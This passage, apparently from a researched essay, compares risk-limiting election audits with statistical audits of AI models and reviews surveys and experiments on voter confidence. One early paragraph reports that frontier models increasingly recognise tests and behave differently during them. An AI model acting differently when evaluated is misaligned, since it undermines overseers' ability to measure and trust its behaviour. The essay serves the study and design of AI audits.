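People can misread ballots, but Hall and colleagues note that the law generally treats the hand count as the true result. AI evaluations have no equivalent official count, and a change of grading method can reverse a finding. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) compared models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen on the same mathematics questions. Automatic scoring put DeepSeek's models about 8 percentage points behind, but they were 6 points ahead after a second process re-examined selected answers. The selection caused part of this reversal, because the second process considered 70 of DeepSeek's answers and only 24 of Qwen's.

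Unlike a mathematics answer, which is right or wrong, a reply about medicines may be safe or unsafe depending on who asked and why. Two careful graders can therefore disagree without either making a mistake. An auditor can resolve such disagreements for the purposes of an audit by writing the grading rules in advance and naming who makes the final decision. The result then holds only under those rules, and members of the public who would have set different rules learn less from it.

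A ballot does not change when someone looks at it, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues reported in 2026 that frontier models can increasingly recognise a test and behave differently during it. More tests would only give a more precise estimate of how a model behaves when tested, which may differ from how it behaves with users. Rivest had a similar worry about malicious code in voting machines and preferred to check the paper records. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to audit transcripts of real use, which the model produced before anyone chose which ones to examine.

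If an election audit fails to confirm the reported outcome, the county counts every ballot. Hall and colleagues explain that officials generally can't replace the winner on statistical grounds alone, because that could turn a right outcome into a wrong one. An AI auditor can likewise regrade every transcript and correct a published figure, but this does not make the model safer. The developer may have to restrict, withdraw or retrain the model, and a retrained model needs a new audit.

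Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the model, the software around it or how people use it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a sequential test for changes in a model's behaviour, which auditors could use to decide when to repeat an audit.

### A claim that fits: 10,000 stored transcripts

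Suppose a developer reports that 98% of 10,000 stored transcripts are safe, and the standard is 95%. Assume also that the record is complete and that everyone accepts the auditor's grades as final. The auditor can then use the running score T from the BRAVO election audit with new multipliers:

1. Set T to 1.
2. Draw a transcript at random from all 10,000 and regrade it.
3. If it is safe, multiply T by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. If it is unsafe, multiply T by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4.
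4. If T has reached 20, stop and accept that the transcripts meet the standard. Otherwise draw again, or regrade all 10,000.

If exactly 95% of the transcripts are safe, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.02/0.05) = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.

If fewer are safe, the average is below 1. As in BRAVO, T then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a set of transcripts that falls short of the standard has at most a 5% chance of passing.

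An audit can pass after 97 transcripts at the earliest, if all of them are safe. One unsafe transcript cancels the gain from about 29 safe ones, so an auditor who finds exactly one will stop at 127 transcripts. If the developer's 98% figure is correct, the logarithm of T rises by about 0.012 per transcript on average. It has to reach about 3, so the audit should take around 250 transcripts.

The audit may take much longer if the developer has exaggerated. If the true share is 96%, the transcripts meet the standard, but T tends to shrink and the auditor will probably have to regrade all 10,000 to confirm that. Adjusting the bets as evidence comes in, which Stark's ALPHA does for elections, would reduce the extra regrading.

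The auditor could also save work by asking for the developer's grade for each transcript before drawing the sample. If the true share is below 95%, the developer must have graded at least 301 unsafe transcripts as safe. A random sample of 99 would miss all of these less than 5% of the time. If the auditor agrees with the developer on all 99, the sample can confirm the claim, just as a single-ballot comparison can confirm a winner.

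A pass supports the claim that at least 95% of these transcripts are safe under these rules. It does not confirm the developer's figure of 98%, just as an election audit confirms the winner but not the exact vote totals. The standard also allows up to 500 unsafe transcripts, and the test counts a rude reply the same as instructions for making a weapon.

Above all, the audit does not show whether the transcripts represent real use. The auditor sampled at random from 10,000 transcripts that somebody else had chosen. Those might come from the developer's own staff, from customers in one country, or from the weeks before an update. If the 10,000 were a random draw from all of one month's conversations, and the auditor could verify that, they would represent the month to within about half a percentage point. They would still reveal little about the next month if the model or its users changed.

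A good average can also hide poor performance in some categories. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examined an AI tool that extracts information about patients' lives, such as their housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The tool agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. It would have passed an audit that compared only its average with the researchers' 83% target, despite often disagreeing with annotators in some categories.

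### Statistical methods that AI auditors already have

The transcript audit is imaginary, but many of its parts exist. The simplest is the error bar. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, chance makes that figure uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found such margins noticeably absent from question-and-answer tests of language models and explained how to calculate them. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. An error bar shows how far chance could have moved a score, but it doesn't determine when an auditor should stop or what to do if the evidence is weak.

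Sequential tests do include a rule for stopping. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), a sceptic bets that a model treats two groups differently, and declares it unfair when one dollar has grown to 1/α dollars. The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which also underlies the election audit, but the starting assumptions differ. Election auditors assume that the reported winner lost and look for evidence against that, while the sceptic starts by assuming that the model is fair. With α set at 5%, the fairness audit therefore limits the chance of calling a fair model unfair, whereas the election audit limits the chance of confirming the wrong winner. If either audit runs out of funding early, the reported winner remains unconfirmed, but the model is still presumed fair.

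Pitsiorlas and colleagues use a test that can either pass or fail a model. They base its thresholds on nominal error rates of 5% for failing a fair model and 20% for passing an unfair one, but do not present these rates as exact guarantees. An audit meant to prevent false assurance would set a stricter limit on wrongful passes.

They tried the test on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with up to 4,000 queries per audit. The number of queries needed depended mainly on how far the gap between men and women in favourable predictions was from the 5-point tolerance. When the gap was 17 points, the auditor needed an average of 191 queries to fail the model. When it was 9 points, the average was 2,349, and a quarter of the audits ended without a verdict. An auditor who could see the model's raw internal score for each person, and tested the gap in those scores instead,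 needed an average of 708 queries in the 9-point case.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues also tested the model with the 17-point gap on a narrower comparison, between only the men and women who earned more than $50,000. The gap on this measure was 7.5 points, which still exceeded the 5-point limit, but 80% of the audits were inconclusive even after the auditor had examined all 3,362 people in the pool. The test treated them as a sample from a larger population, so the evidence still wasn't strong enough. A risk-limiting audit would have treated them as the complete set and reported the 7.5-point gap. Which approach is right depends on whether the claim concerns those 3,362 people or everyone the model will ever assess.

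These tests draw cases at random, but a red team looks for weak spots and chooses each case based on the last one. Zhou and colleagues adapt the betting method to this kind of search. One score measures the evidence that the model has a weakness, meaning a group of at least 5% of inputs on which it falls below a target accuracy. A second score measures the evidence that the auditor's strategy will not find one. A model can fail early, and in simulations with a planted weakness, an auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 cases. But Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably pass a model before the auditor completes a search of preset length.

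What a pass shows also depends on how good the search was. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed simulated models that had the planted weakness. Those passes were mathematically correct because the models had survived those particular audits. A pass shows that a model has no weakness only if the auditor's strategy is sure to find any weakness eventually and the search is long enough.

### A claim that does not fit: one failure in a million

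Suppose a developer claims that fewer than one use in a million will end in a serious failure. If the rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests would be (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about three million. After three million tests without a failure, the developer could therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. If one test ended in a serious failure, the developer would need about 4.7 million tests in total.

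A developer that comfortably meets the standard could still fail this test. If its real rate is one failure in two million, the chance of three million tests without a failure is only about 22%. Election auditors who draw an unlucky sample can count every ballot, but AI evaluators have no equivalent because they can't check every future use.

The grading would also have to be very accurate. If graders mistook one safe output in a thousand for a failure, they would raise about 3,000 false alarms in three million tests. If they missed half of the real failures, finding no failures would support only an upper limit of two failures in a million. Reading all three million outputs at one minute each would take 50,000 hours.

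The tests must also be independent and resemble real use. Three million rewordings of one question would not qualify, nor would three million tests that the model could distinguish from real use. Even failures this rare matter. Angell and colleagues point out that one harmful output per million queries means about one a day at a million queries a day. At a billion queries a day, it would mean about a thousand.

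Researchers have found ways to estimate the probability of rare failures with far fewer tests. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity, then count that version's harmful outputs, weighting each by how likely the original model is to write the same text relative to the unsafe version. An output that the unsafe version is a thousand times more likely to write counts as one thousandth of a harmful output. The method can estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. Even if it needed 20 times fewer tests for the one-in-a-million claim, the auditor would still have to run about 150,000. The auditor would also need access to the model's internals.

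In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. They estimate the probability p that each test question produces a given bad behaviour, then convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of questions scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest score among, say, 90,000 questions.

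Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their tests of the worst question's risk, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which they note could give developers a false sense of security. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as real ones. These forecasts can help a developer decide what to fix before release, but they cannot replace a risk limit because they don't limit the chance that an unsafe model passes.

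### What is worth borrowing

AI auditors could borrow the principle behind the risk-limiting method even where its guarantee does not carry over. They would state how much error is tolerable before testing, then keep gathering evidence until it is strong enough. Older election audits stopped after a fixed sample, whatever it showed. An AI red team can also stop regardless of what it has found if nobody has decided in advance which findings would delay a release.

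Suppose a developer commits to releasing a model only if tests support a failure rate below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. That takes about 30,000 failure-free tests, which is feasible if software can recognise failures automatically. If a test fails, the developer has to run more tests, make a narrower claim or hold the model back. The auditor could also ask for deeper access, which greatly reduced the number of queries in one of the fairness audits. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, the developer cannot make the claim, even if that is because the testing budget ran out. Some safe models would be released later, which is a real drawback, but an audit meant to prevent false assurance should err in that direction.

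The main danger is that people will take a precise figure for a narrow claim as support for a broad one. "Audited at a 5% risk limit" sounds scientific, and a customer could easily take it to mean that the product is 95% safe. Brundage and colleagues call a related mistake an "abstraction error", which is drawing a conclusion about a whole system or company from a check of one component. Stark (2022), who invented risk-limiting audits, has a similar complaint about statistical models in general. He writes in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* that people tend to take a number seriously once it exists and pay little attention to where it came from.

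Better statistics cannot remove this danger, because people can misread the headline even when the calculation is correct. But vague assurances can be misread in the same way, and they are harder to prove wrong. The principle is therefore worth borrowing when customers or regulators need to rely on the claim and the auditor publishes the claim with the number. Another auditor could check the claim that "at least 95% of the 10,000 conversations stored in March were safe under the attached rules", but could not check "certified 95% safe". Only audits that can end in a full count, as the transcript audit can, should be called "risk-limiting".

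## What surveys show about confidence in elections

Since the disputed presidential election of 2000, pollsters have regularly asked Americans whether they believe the vote count. MIT Election Lab's *Voter confidence* reports that the strongest influence on their answers is whether their candidate won. Confidence rises among supporters of the winning side and falls among supporters of the losing side, a pattern political scientists call the winner effect. This makes it hard to judge an election or an audit by the confidence that follows, because confidence can fall among the losing side's supporters even when the count is perfect.

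### The 2024 election, day by day

Clinton (2025), in *Contingent Confidence*, measured the winner effect around the 2024 presidential election with three sets of interviews:

- More than 48,000 registered voters answered once each, on almost every day from mid-October to mid-December. Just before and after Election Day there were about 2,000 interviews a day.
- Another 6,000 registered voters answered in October and again in December, so Clinton could see which people had changed their minds.
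- About 1,400 local election officials, school board members and other local policymakers answered, in equal numbers before and after the election.

All respondents rated how likely it was that votes nationwide were counted accurately. Clinton classed them as confident only if they chose "extremely likely" or "very likely" from five possible answers.

Republican confidence rose from about 25% to 56% as soon as the television networks projected that Donald Trump had won. Democratic confidence fell from about 75% to 63%. By mid-December there was no statistically detectable difference between the parties, and almost 40% of each still lacked confidence.

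No state had changed its vote-counting method overnight. Any reassurance from a smooth Election Day should have reached Democrats too. People's confidence in their own state's count changed in much the same way, although procedures differ from state to state.

Most people did not change their minds. Of the 1,200 Republicans Clinton interviewed twice, 37.5% became confident and 58.2% did not change. Of the 1,493 Democrats, 17.5% lost confidence and 73.1% did not change. The changes were somewhat larger among people who felt much warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Clinton suspects motivated reasoning, since it may be easier to doubt the count than to accept that most voters rejected your side.

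People could also show a winner effect while reasoning sensibly from a mistaken suspicion. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that the other side has rigged the election. The voter's candidate has a 10% chance of winning if the election is rigged and a 50% chance if it isn't. By the rules of probability, a win should cut the suspicion from 40% to 12%, and a loss should raise it to 55%. The voter's confidence in the count would therefore rise by 28 points or fall by 15, even though the count was accurate.

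Confidence among local Republican officeholders and officials roughly doubled, much as it did among Republican voters, while their Democratic counterparts stayed highly confident throughout. Republicans who run elections were almost 30 points more confident than other local Republican politicians before the election, and still 20 points more confident afterwards. Knowing how the count works may have reassured them, or people who already trusted elections may have been more likely to take the job.

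Other surveys found similar changes with different questions. Kousser, Prather and colleagues surveyed separate samples of more than 4,000 people before and after the 2024 election, and counted "somewhat confident" as confident (*How Did Trust in Elections Change After the 2024 Presidential Contest?*). Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think U.S. elections are fair* (2025) describes a panel of 6,175 adults who said whether they agreed that American elections are fair. Stewart cites an Economist/YouGov poll on the fairness of the 2020 election.

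| Election and source | Winning side, before and after | Losing side, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, Stewart | Democrats, 54% to 84% | Republicans, 46% to 25% |
| 2024, Clinton | Republicans, about 25% to 56% | Democrats, about 75% to 63% |
| 2024, Kousser and colleagues | Republicans, 54% to 82% | Democrats, 89% to 77% |
| 2024, Good Authority | Trump supporters, 28% to 55% | Harris supporters, 82% to 74% |

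Reported confidence varies widely with the wording of the question, so a single figure for "confidence in elections" means little without the question. But the winning side's confidence rose by 27 to 31 points every time. The losing side's drop varied more, from 21 points in 2020 to between 8 and 12 in 2024.

### The result and what party leaders said about it

The drop may have been smaller in 2024 partly because Kamala Harris promptly conceded, whereas Trump spent the months after the 2020 election claiming that it was stolen. Clinton can't separate the effect of the result from the effect of what leaders said about it, because voters learned of both at almost the same time and the surveys measure the combined effect.

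Republican leaders changed their message after they won. Their slogans before the 2024 election included "Too Big to Rig", a call for a margin large enough to overcome the fraud they assumed would occur. After the election, they largely stopped alleging fraud. Good Authority cites Representative Jim Jordan, who had tried to prevent certification of the 2020 result but, when asked, agreed that the 2024 election had been free and fair. A Republican voter who gained confidence that week could have been reacting to the victory, the change of message, or both. To tell these apart, researchers would have to know how the same voters would have reacted if Trump had won and kept alleging fraud.

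The speed of the change suggests that the result itself mattered, since Clinton notes that people usually adopt their leaders' views more gradually. Republican confidence also doubled even though years of Republican warnings should have held it down. Still, Democrats were twice as likely to be confident in the national count after losing in 2024 as Republicans were after losing in 2020. Leaders' reactions are a plausible cause of this difference, though the two elections differed in other ways, including which party lost.

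Opinions about mail ballots are better evidence that leaders influence confidence. Trump attacked mail voting throughout the 2020 campaign. Stewart found that Republicans were less confident in their own state's count if Trump had lost the state. Among the states he lost, Republicans' confidence was another 15 points lower, on average, where most people had voted by mail. *State Confidence in Elections*, by Loffredo and Stewart, found that in elections from 2012 to 2024, heavy mail voting and slow counting were associated with lower confidence among Republicans but not among Democrats. Voters of both parties in a state use the same procedures and wait for the same count, so the procedures alone can't explain the difference.

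### One's own vote and everyone else's

Stewart and colleagues collected polls from 2000 to 2020 and tracked the share of people who gave the most confident answer. On average, this share was about 40 percentage points higher for people's own vote than for the nation's count. The gap was smaller towards the end of the period. In 2016, 54% were fully confident about their own vote and 24% about the country's.

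The long decline in confidence before 2020 was mostly among Republicans. From one presidential election to the next, the share of Republicans with full confidence in their own vote fell by an average of 10.8 points, and the share with full confidence in the nation's count fell by 14.9. Democrats showed no lasting trend until 2020, when the share with full confidence in the nation's count rose to 52%, from 29% in 2016. The Republican share fell from about 20% to 8% over the same four years. Because the Democratic rise was larger, the national average was higher after the 2020 election than after the 2016 one, even though a crowd stormed the Capitol that winter to overturn the result.

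People trust the count of their own vote much more than the national total, even though the total is made up of individual votes. Stewart argues that they judge their own vote by experience and the national count by what politicians tell them. In a 2020 survey of 18,200 registered voters, 98% of those who voted in person had no problem with their registration and 97% had none with the equipment. Among in-person voters who called the experience mostly positive, 94% were confident in the count of their own ballot, compared with 68% of other in-person voters.

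This is one of the few signs in the surveys that confidence responds to actual problems. But a voter in the Ocean Township school board race could have had no trouble at the polls even though the voting system counted some ballots twice. Similarly, people who use an AI product every day may find that all their own conversations go well while someone else's ends in a serious failure.

### Whether better rules and better administration help

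Legislatures often promise that a new election law will restore confidence. When the US Supreme Court upheld Indiana's photo-ID law, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that public confidence was a legitimate reason for it. Stewart reports that later research has consistently found no increase in confidence from such laws. Stewart also cites research by Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan suggesting that institutional reforms have little influence on whether citizens think their elections are clean, in the United States or elsewhere.

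Loffredo and Stewart found that passing election laws, whether to expand or to restrict voting, did not raise confidence among supporters of either party and probably lowered it. Stewart's earlier essay suggests a possible reason. A bill gives legislators an occasion to talk about fraud, and the publicity keeps doubts alive long after they would otherwise have faded.

These findings don't prove that the public ignores real improvements. If a photo-ID law prevents very few false votes, it barely changes the accuracy of the count, so people have no reason to become more confident. A better test is whether people are more confident where officials run elections well.

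*County Election Administration Promotes Voter Confidence in US Elections for Election Losers* (Ritter, 2026) compares voters' answers in a national survey with an index of how well elections were run in more than 3,000 counties and similar jurisdictions between 2012 and 2022. The index has 19 components, including the share of mail ballots that officials reject, the share of ballots cast but not counted, and whether there are audits. Supporters of the losing party were more confident where administration was better, while supporters of the winning party were not, so good administration narrowed the gap between them.

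The finding is encouraging because losers are the people it is most important to convince. But good administration was not randomly assigned, so other differences between counties may explain part of it. Much of the index also measures how easy it is to vote, for instance whether illness, disability or registration problems keep people away. Losers in high-scoring counties may therefore be responding to short queues and helpful staff, without knowing any more than anyone else about the accuracy of the count.

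Other evidence is mixed. Ritter cites a 2015 study in which people in states with better-run elections were more likely to view elections as legitimate. *Causes and Consequences of Confidence in Democratic Elections* (Donovan and Bowler, 2026) reports that a newer study by DeRagon and Tolbert found no link between a state's election performance and confidence in its elections. Counties may be a better unit of analysis than states, since they do most of the work that voters see. The effect may also be real but too small to detect reliably.

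Comparisons between countries are no more decisive. Across 38 democracies, Donovan and Bowler found a correlation of 0.47 between public confidence in elections and experts' ratings of electoral integrity, which means the ratings account for about 22% of the variation in confidence. Germany is near the top on both measures, with 76% of people confident and an expert score of 84 out of 100. But Brazil's score of 70 is well above the American score of 54, and only 27% of Brazilians had confidence in elections, compared with 41% of Americans. The correlation also weakens when researchers include all the countries in the survey.

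Some distrust of elections may have little to do with how they are run. Donovan and Bowler note that people with low confidence in elections also tend to distrust banks, the press, universities and even charities. Improving a county's vote count is unlikely to change that. Explaining the safeguards may not help much either. In a large field study in Texas, messages to conservatives about election laws and security had no effect on their confidence in the count.

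### Georgia in 2020 and Arizona in 2021

Two hand counts after the 2020 election, in Georgia and Arizona, show that a good audit and a bad one may have similar effects on public opinion. Joe Biden narrowly won both states, and Trump's supporters disputed the results.

In Georgia, the Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, ordered a risk-limiting audit of the presidential race, as state law allowed, and county election workers carried it out. Biden led by only about 12,000 votes out of five million. At a 5% risk limit, the ballot-polling method BRAVO would have needed about a million draws to confirm a lead that small, so the counties counted every ballot by hand. The workers found several thousand ballots that a few counties had left out of their original totals. Adding these reduced Biden's lead but did not change the winner.

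In Arizona, Republican leaders of the state senate hired Cyber Ninjas to examine about 2.1 million ballots from Maricopa County. The company had no experience auditing elections and followed no established standard. Its hand count, published in September 2021, also showed that Biden had won, with a margin 360 votes larger than the official one. The company still questioned many thousands of ballots in its report, and county officials rejected those claims.

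National polls do not show that either count persuaded many of Trump's supporters. Republican confidence had collapsed within a day of the 2020 election, before either count began. Shortly before the 2022 midterms, long after both counts had finished, 31% of Trump supporters in the panel that Good Authority describes thought American elections were fair, compared with 78% of the people who would later support Harris.

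These polls are weak evidence of how either count affected confidence. Most respondents lived in neither state, many had probably never heard of either count, and confidence might have been lower without Georgia's. Stewart cites no before-and-after polling to support the judgment that the Arizona review probably deepened distrust. Both hand counts also showed that Trump had lost, a result his supporters did not want. Even a poll that found them equally unmoved by the two counts could not establish whether they had noticed that only one followed proper rules.

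Georgia's audit made the result more trustworthy because it found uncounted ballots and gave courts and officials a complete count of the paper ballots to rely on. A poll would not have measured this benefit.

### The November 2026 midterms

People can be more confident in an upcoming election when their party holds the White House. In April 2020, under Trump, 75% of Republicans expected November's elections to be fair and accurate, according to Pew Research Center's *Confidence in the fairness and accuracy of elections is lower*. In August 2022, under Biden, only 46% did. Pew Research Center's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections fairness and accuracy* (2026) reports that Democrats' confidence rose from 46% in 2020 to 81% in 2022, then fell to 77% in 2024 and 58% in July 2026, with Trump back in office. By then the gap between the parties had disappeared, but only because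 both had doubts. Overall confidence was 55%, the lowest of the four surveys.

Swenson and Sanders (2026), in *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans'*, found a similar decline in an October poll. Among registered Democrats, confidence in an accurate count had fallen from 75% in 2022 to 55%. One Democrat in Illinois feared that Republicans would intimidate voters or seize ballots. This fear is about what people in power might do, so it could be a reasonable response to a real change in risk, but the poll doesn't show whether it was justified.

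Democrats then won the midterms, and their confidence recovered. A survey by the States United Democracy Center, an advocacy group that works with state officials on elections, polled the same 1,222 Americans before and after the vote. The share of Democrats who were confident that elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%.

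The drop since 2024 was much larger. NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) cites a University of California San Diego poll in which 52% of Republicans trusted the midterm count, down from more than 80% after Trump's victory two years earlier. Kousser and colleagues, at the same university, had found a similar level, 54%, just before the 2024 election, so the 28-point gain from Trump's victory had disappeared by the midterms.

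After Harris lost and conceded in 2024, 77% of Democrats trusted the national count, compared with 52% of Republicans after Trump initially accepted his party's losses in the 2026 midterms. The comparison is rough because it sets a presidential election against a midterm, but the difference suggests that accepting one defeat does not quickly undo years of fraud claims.

Pew interviewed 7,692 people who said they had voted in the midterms. Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, reports that 81% of those who backed Republicans, and nearly all of those who backed Democrats, were confident in the count of their own ballot. *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026) gives more of the results by party:

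| | Voted for a Democrat for the House | Voted for a Republican for the House |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in the count of their own ballot | 98% | 81% |
| Confident in the national count of ballots cast at polling places | 97% | 76% |
| Confident in the national count of mail ballots | 94% | 44% |
| Thought the elections were run well nationwide | 97% | 63% |

Republicans' doubts were greatest about mail ballots, which their leaders had criticised most. But people who had voted by mail were about as confident in the count of their own ballot (91%) as people who had voted in person (90%). Part of that similarity may come from who chooses to vote by mail. Official audits in Georgia and Colorado had confirmed the midterm results they checked.

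### Whether confidence would respond to a real failure

In all these surveys, confidence changed sharply, but as far as anyone can tell, the accuracy of the count did not. A rise in confidence after an audit is therefore weak evidence that the audit was good.

It is much harder to say what would happen to confidence if a count were wrong. To learn whether confidence tracks accuracy, researchers need to compare accurate elections with inaccurate ones, and nearly all the large surveys concern elections with the right winner. Florida in 2000 is the obvious exception, but there is no earlier series of polls to compare with those taken afterward. National polls reach too few of the affected voters to measure the effect of smaller failures. About 6,800 people voted in the Ocean Township race, and a random sample of 10,000 American adults would on average include fewer than one of them.

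Voters who had a bad experience at the polls were less confident in their own vote, which suggests that people respond to failures they can see, but they can't see a wrong total. If an undiscovered software fault gave the presidency to the loser, and voters reacted to the announced result as they did in 2024, confidence would rise by 31 points on the side that benefited and fall by 12 on the side that really won. With parties of equal size, average confidence would rise by nearly 10 points despite the wrong result.

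## Experiments on election audits and voter confidence

Experiments can separate the effect of an audit from the winner effect, which polls can't easily do. Researchers randomly choose who reads about an audit, so any difference in confidence between the groups comes from what they read or from chance.

### Whether it helps to know that an audit took place

Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, surveyed 2,000 Americans after the 2022 midterms. They told everyone that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. A control group learned nothing more, and three other groups, also chosen at random, read about audits:

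- One group read that there had been audits and that none changed the outcome.
- Another read the same, and also that one state had found a 0.02% difference in the total vote count.
- The last group read that the difference was 1%.

Everyone then rated their confidence that the candidate with the most votes had won. Reading only that audits had left the outcome unchanged made no detectable difference. Texts that also gave the size of the discrepancy raised confidence by 0.060 when the discrepancy was 0.02% and by 0.055 when it was 1%. Both effects are small, about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers differ). None of the texts significantly raised confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended. When Jaffe and colleagues included people who had failed attention checks, the 1% effect shrank to 0.034 and was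 no longer statistically significant.

The experiment may understate how much news of an audit affects trust. Before it began, all participants, including the control group, had read that audits confirm election results and had answered eight questions about audits. Many people in the control group may have assumed that this election was audited too, and no group read that it wasn't. In an earlier experiment by Traugott and Conrad, which Jaffe and colleagues cite, people did trust a result more after learning of an audit.

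Oddly, reporting a discrepancy reassured people more than simply stating that the outcome stood. A precise figure may suggest that somebody checked, but the experiment can't test that explanation. People also reacted about equally to discrepancies of 0.02% and 1%. In a state with five million voters, such as Georgia in 2020, those would be 1,000 and 50,000 votes, and 50,000 is about four times Biden's lead there.

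### Which audits people prefer

Jaffe and colleagues also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between profiles whose features vary at random. Each respondent compared two imaginary counties three times, each time picking the one whose election results inspired more confidence. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed a county's chance of being chosen. An asterisk marks differences too small to distinguish from chance.

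| Feature | All respondents | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit results posted publicly, rather than withheld | +22 | +23 | +24 |
| Audit results given to the media, rather than withheld | +18 | +17 | +19 |
| 10% of ballots audited, rather than 1% | +15 | +18 | +12 |
| 5% of ballots audited, rather than 1% | +8 | +11 | +6 |
| Outside contractor as auditor, rather than local officials | +3 | +12 | −5 |
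| 10 errors found, rather than none | +1* | +4* | 0* |
| 100 errors found, rather than none | +1* | +7 | −4* |
| Republican winner, rather than a Democrat | −2* | +15 | −14 |

Supporters of both parties gave publication the most weight. Respondents also gave it the most weight when they rated each county separately instead of choosing between two, and the audited share still mattered.

Respondents slightly preferred contractors overall, but Republicans and Democrats disagreed. Jaffe and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from the reviews of the 2020 result in Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians hired outsiders and Democrats attacked the work as partisan. The winner effect was strong even in an imaginary county, where a win for the respondent's own party had about as much effect as auditing ten times as many ballots.

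The number of errors an audit found had no consistent effect. Republicans were more likely to choose a county whose audit had found 100 errors than one whose audit had found none. Most Republicans in the survey believed that officials miscount more than 5% of ballots, so they may have taken a perfect result as a sign that nobody had checked properly.

### Whether it is reasonable to ignore small errors

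If errors hardly affect confidence, an audit that finds problems could reassure the public as much as one that finds none. Jaffe and colleagues argue that voters are being rational, because a count is meant to identify the winner and a few misread ballots in a correctly called race don't change who won.

Small errors are also normal, so a voter who lost faith over ten misread ballots would have to distrust nearly every election. Jaffe and colleagues cite their own earlier estimates that audits rarely find more than a dozen discrepancies and almost never more than 100. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, compiles audit results from across the country.

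People did report less confidence when errors were large compared with the winner's lead. In a separate question, Jaffe and colleagues described a candidate who had won by 1,000 votes and an audit that differed from the first count by 10, 100 or 500 votes. Average confidence was 0.05 lower with a difference of 100 than with a difference of 10, and 0.15 lower with a difference of 500.

The reply works less well for the conjoint experiment, where nobody knew the winner's lead. If a random 1% of a county's ballots contained 100 errors, the whole county would have about 10,000, but if a random 10% contained 100, it would have only about 1,000. To judge whether 100 errors mattered, a voter would need to know both the share of ballots checked and the winner's lead.

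Respondents in the first experiment could also assume that no audit had changed the outcome, whereas real voters have to trust the auditors about that. Ignoring small errors is reasonable if the audit would probably have exposed a wrong winner, but much less reasonable if it wouldn't have.

### What happens when people learn the sample size

The smallest audits in the conjoint experiment covered 1% of ballots, far more than a risk-limiting audit needs in a large election with a clear winner. Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) report in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* that Denver counted about 394,000 votes in 2020 and its audit required a sample of 523 at a 4% risk limit. They also calculate that, in the best case, 166 ballots could have been enough to audit Kenya's 2017 presidential election, which had 15.6 million votes, at a 1% risk limit.

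Dalela and colleagues suspected that such numbers would alarm voters. In March 2021 they recruited 105 US residents online and described an imaginary election with about three million votes and a lead of up to 20% of the vote. Participants then went through three steps:

1. They read that officials would hold a risk-limiting audit, using a sample whose size depended on the winner's lead. At this point, 70% thought the audit would strengthen their confidence, or might.
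2. They named the smallest number of ballots that auditors should check. The median answer was 6.9% of all ballots, or about 200,000.
3. They read how many ballots the auditors had actually checked, which ranged from 51 to 2,372 (0.0016% to 0.08%), and that the auditors were 99% certain of the outcome. Only 44% now thought the audit would strengthen their confidence, or might.

A third of the participants went from a positive answer to a negative one. Nearly everyone whose final answer was negative said the sample was too small, and a few took it as a sign that the authorities weren't making a serious effort. Of the 83 people who named a usable number, only 5 asked for as few ballots as the method required, while 12 wanted a full recount. Positive answers fell from 20 to 9 among the 23 Republicans and from 33 to 25 among the 50 Democrats. The groups are small, but Republicans were the people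 whose confidence most needed raising in 2021.

The order of the questions may have exaggerated the fall, because someone who has just asked for 200,000 ballots is likely to find 500 disappointing. The researchers also described a 1% risk limit as 99% certainty about the outcome, which is the usual misreading, and did not explain why a small random sample can be enough. The participants were probably younger and better educated than the public. The percentages are therefore rough, but the fall was far too large to be chance.

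Dalela and colleagues suggest checking more ballots than the method requires, or splitting a national audit into many local ones, which also increases the total checked. A modest increase might achieve little, because within the range they tested, people who saw larger samples did not lose significantly less confidence than people who saw smaller ones. Satisfying the median participant would mean examining about 200,000 ballots by hand, which would lose most of the savings that make these audits practical.

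It may be cheaper to explain where the number comes from. Most participants said they would be more confident if the number came from a method in a freely available scientific paper, a recommendation from independent experts or an agreement among all the parties. Court decisions, existing laws and recommendations from non-governmental organisations appealed to them less. Election officials who run a risk-limiting audit can truthfully point to published papers, and some could also seek the parties' agreement in advance.

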